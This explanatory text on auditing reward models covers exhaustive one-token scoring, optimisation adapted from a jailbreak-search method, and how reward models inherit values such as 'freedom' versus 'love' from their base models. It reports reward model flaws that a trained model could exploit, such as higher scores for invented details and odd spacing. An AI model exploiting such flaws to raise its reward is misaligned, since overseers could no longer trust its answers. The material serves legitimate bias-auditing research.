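Ordinary sampling would probably have missed the lowest-scoring answers. A chat model asked repeatedly for the greatest thing ever will give many forms of "love" but hardly any slurs, code fragments or names of ethnic groups. The Gemma language models' token probabilities don't reveal the problem either. When Christian and colleagues added up each token's log probabilities for the "best" and "worst" questions, the offensive words that the reward models ranked lowest were not at the bottom.

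Testing tokens at random wouldn't help much. A random sample of 3,000 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary has a 1.2% chance of including any particular token, and only about a 21% chance of including at least one of the 20 lowest-scoring tokens. Someone who already suspected a bias against certain groups could have tested those groups' names, but exhaustive testing also finds problems nobody suspected.

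However, the lowest scores may have little direct effect on training. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers the language model writes, and the language model will rarely write a slur in reply to this question. The scores matter more if mentioning a group also lowers the score of a normal paragraph, but the one-token test can't show whether it does.

### Two tokens, three tokens and longer answers

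As answers get longer, there are soon too many to test them all. The times in the table assume a machine that scores 1,000 answers a second.

| Length of answer | Answers, Gemma | Time | Answers, Llama 3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 256,000 | 4 minutes | 128,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 6.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2 years | 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 6 months |
| 3 tokens | 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 530,000 years | 2.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 66,000 years |

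These figures are for a single prompt. A company with a thousand such machines could score every two-token answer for Gemma in under a day, but the three-token answers would take about 530 years, and a typical chatbot answer has hundreds of tokens.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues therefore switched from complete search to optimisation. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which others had developed to find jailbreaks. The method starts from a string such as "x x x" and picks candidate replacement tokens using the gradient, which estimates how the score would respond to small changes in the input. It then tries some of these and continues from the result. The string's length stays fixed, and the method can search for either the highest or the lowest score.

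In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the best single token for the "greatest" question was "LOVE", with a score of 4.6. The search quickly found short strings that scored 9.0 and 9.4 by combining "LOVE" or "LIFE" with the asterisks that make text bold. When allowed longer strings, it produced an ungrammatical mixture of praise, love and "Cheers friend!" that scored 9.7 on a similar question.

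Scoring all 256,000 tokens shows that no one-token answer scores above 4.6. An optimisation gives no such upper limit. It shows that some answer scores at least 9.7, but the search may have missed a very different string with a higher score.

### Do single words predict the scores of real answers?

Scoring whole sentences can give different results from scoring single words. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models, including two of the ten above, on pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence continues a short text with a stereotype and the other contradicts the stereotype. One of those two models, an 8-billion-parameter model by the company Skywork, scored the sentence against the stereotype higher in about 57% of the pairs about race, but only 36% of the pairs about gender.

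So the low scores for the names of some groups don't mean that reward models favour racist sentences. Both results may have the same cause, if training taught the models to avoid anything that resembles racial hostility. An auditor who looked only at one-token scores could easily have expected the opposite result for race and missed the problem with gender. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that results for the same kind of bias can differ between tests. The other shared model showed almost no gender bias in a test that swapped pronouns, but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models they studied closely.

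*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven other reward models' scores for possible survey answers with the opinions of different groups of Americans. The scores matched some groups' opinions better than others', and the order of the groups was fairly similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The models varied more in which stereotypes they rewarded. These results support the broader claim that reward models treat groups unequally, but the paper didn't test whether a group's one-token score predicts how a model treats that group.

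Many faults can't appear in a one-token answer. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose features that a reward model might wrongly favour and to rewrite answers with and without each feature. They found that a newer Skywork reward model often gives higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. It also rewarded invented details about events that never happened. They found the spacing bias partly by luck, because the search began from a sampled answer that happened to contain a typing error.

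In the same study, formatting an answer as a list changed the score by an average of only 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide. Testing every answer to one prompt may therefore be a poor way to predict scores on another.

Other faults depend on how parts of an answer relate to each other. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on choosing between correct and incorrect answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting some doubt. Testing for this fault requires a response that contains both the expression of doubt and the answer, which takes far more than one token.

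Developers can also try to summarise a reward model's behaviour on real answers. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a language model to write marking guides that lead another model to make the same choices as the reward model. One guide showed that the reward model gave high scores to concrete results even when they contained minor errors. Such guides are easy to read and cover realistic answers, but for that reward model, a model using them made the same choice on only about 76% of new pairs of answers.

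### "Freedom" and "Love" in the base models

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" in two reward models with the same training data suggests that part of the difference comes from their base models. The first study found only weak evidence for this. Base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar the models' rankings were, but most of this disappeared once the analysis included leaderboard position. The two factors are hard to separate because the three largest Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while the Llama-based ones all ranked between 10th and 20th.

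In a much stronger follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships such as love and friendship). For most of this work, they scored only words from such dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary so that they could test more prompts.

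On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words (about individual goals) higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words (about relationships) lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as one would expect if the scores reflect what each model treats as good. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. In the complete vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

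Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers, first in the versions trained to follow instructions and then in the versions with only pre-training. Both comparisons showed the same pattern, so the difference was present before any training on human preferences.

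A second method compares the two language models over their whole shared vocabulary. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes moving too far from the starting model. In theory, training with this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Conversely, if a token has probability p in one model and q in another, log(q/p) acts as the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

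The trouble is that tokens that neither model would ever write can have enormous ratios. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability:

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Suppose a word has probability 0.1 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama. Its log ratio is 1.6 and its weighted score is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of 10<sup>−12</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but a weighted score of only about 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

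To test this measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When the team compared the copy with the original, using the chat format from that training, those ten words had the highest scores. They then compared Gemma with Llama on the "greatest" question. Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second-lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma models with seven Llama models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

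### How long the difference lasts in training

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the team trained. They trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for each of the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data and settings. Any systematic difference between the resulting reward models must therefore come from the models they started with.

During training on about 77,000 preference pairs collected by Skywork, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first third and then stayed roughly constant. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

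The team also used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove the gap. The team then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, whose reward model leaned even more towards communion. Even the largest set did not close that model's gap from the others.

Two reward models from an outside developer still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The comparison is less fair because their training deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its leanings too. The experiments also used small models, and the published training curves cover only one question.

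These results partly answer the question about untrained abilities by showing that a reward model can inherit values from its base model that its preference data did not teach. Preference data, like the toy safety adapter's training set, leaves many cases open, and the base model influences how the reward model scores them. Inspecting the data would not have revealed that one reward model would favour "freedom" and the other "love".

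Some evidence suggests that the base model has the same influence on whole sentences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models with higher benchmark scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but this link disappeared when they compared only models from the same family. The choice of base model was a better predictor than benchmark scores. The study didn't control the training data, so it is weaker evidence than the paired training runs.

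An auditor should therefore repeat the one-token test whenever the base model changes, even if the preference data stays the same. The base model's token probabilities can give an early warning, since one run of the model produces them for the whole vocabulary.

The base model's leanings can also reach a finished chat model by two routes. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the chat model close to its starting point, and the reward model adds the leanings of the model it was built on. If both start from the same base, the reward may reinforce a leaning that the developer hoped it would correct. Christian and colleagues did not measure this effect, but a developer could train one copy of a chat model against the Gemma-based reward model and another against the Llama-based one, then compare what they write.
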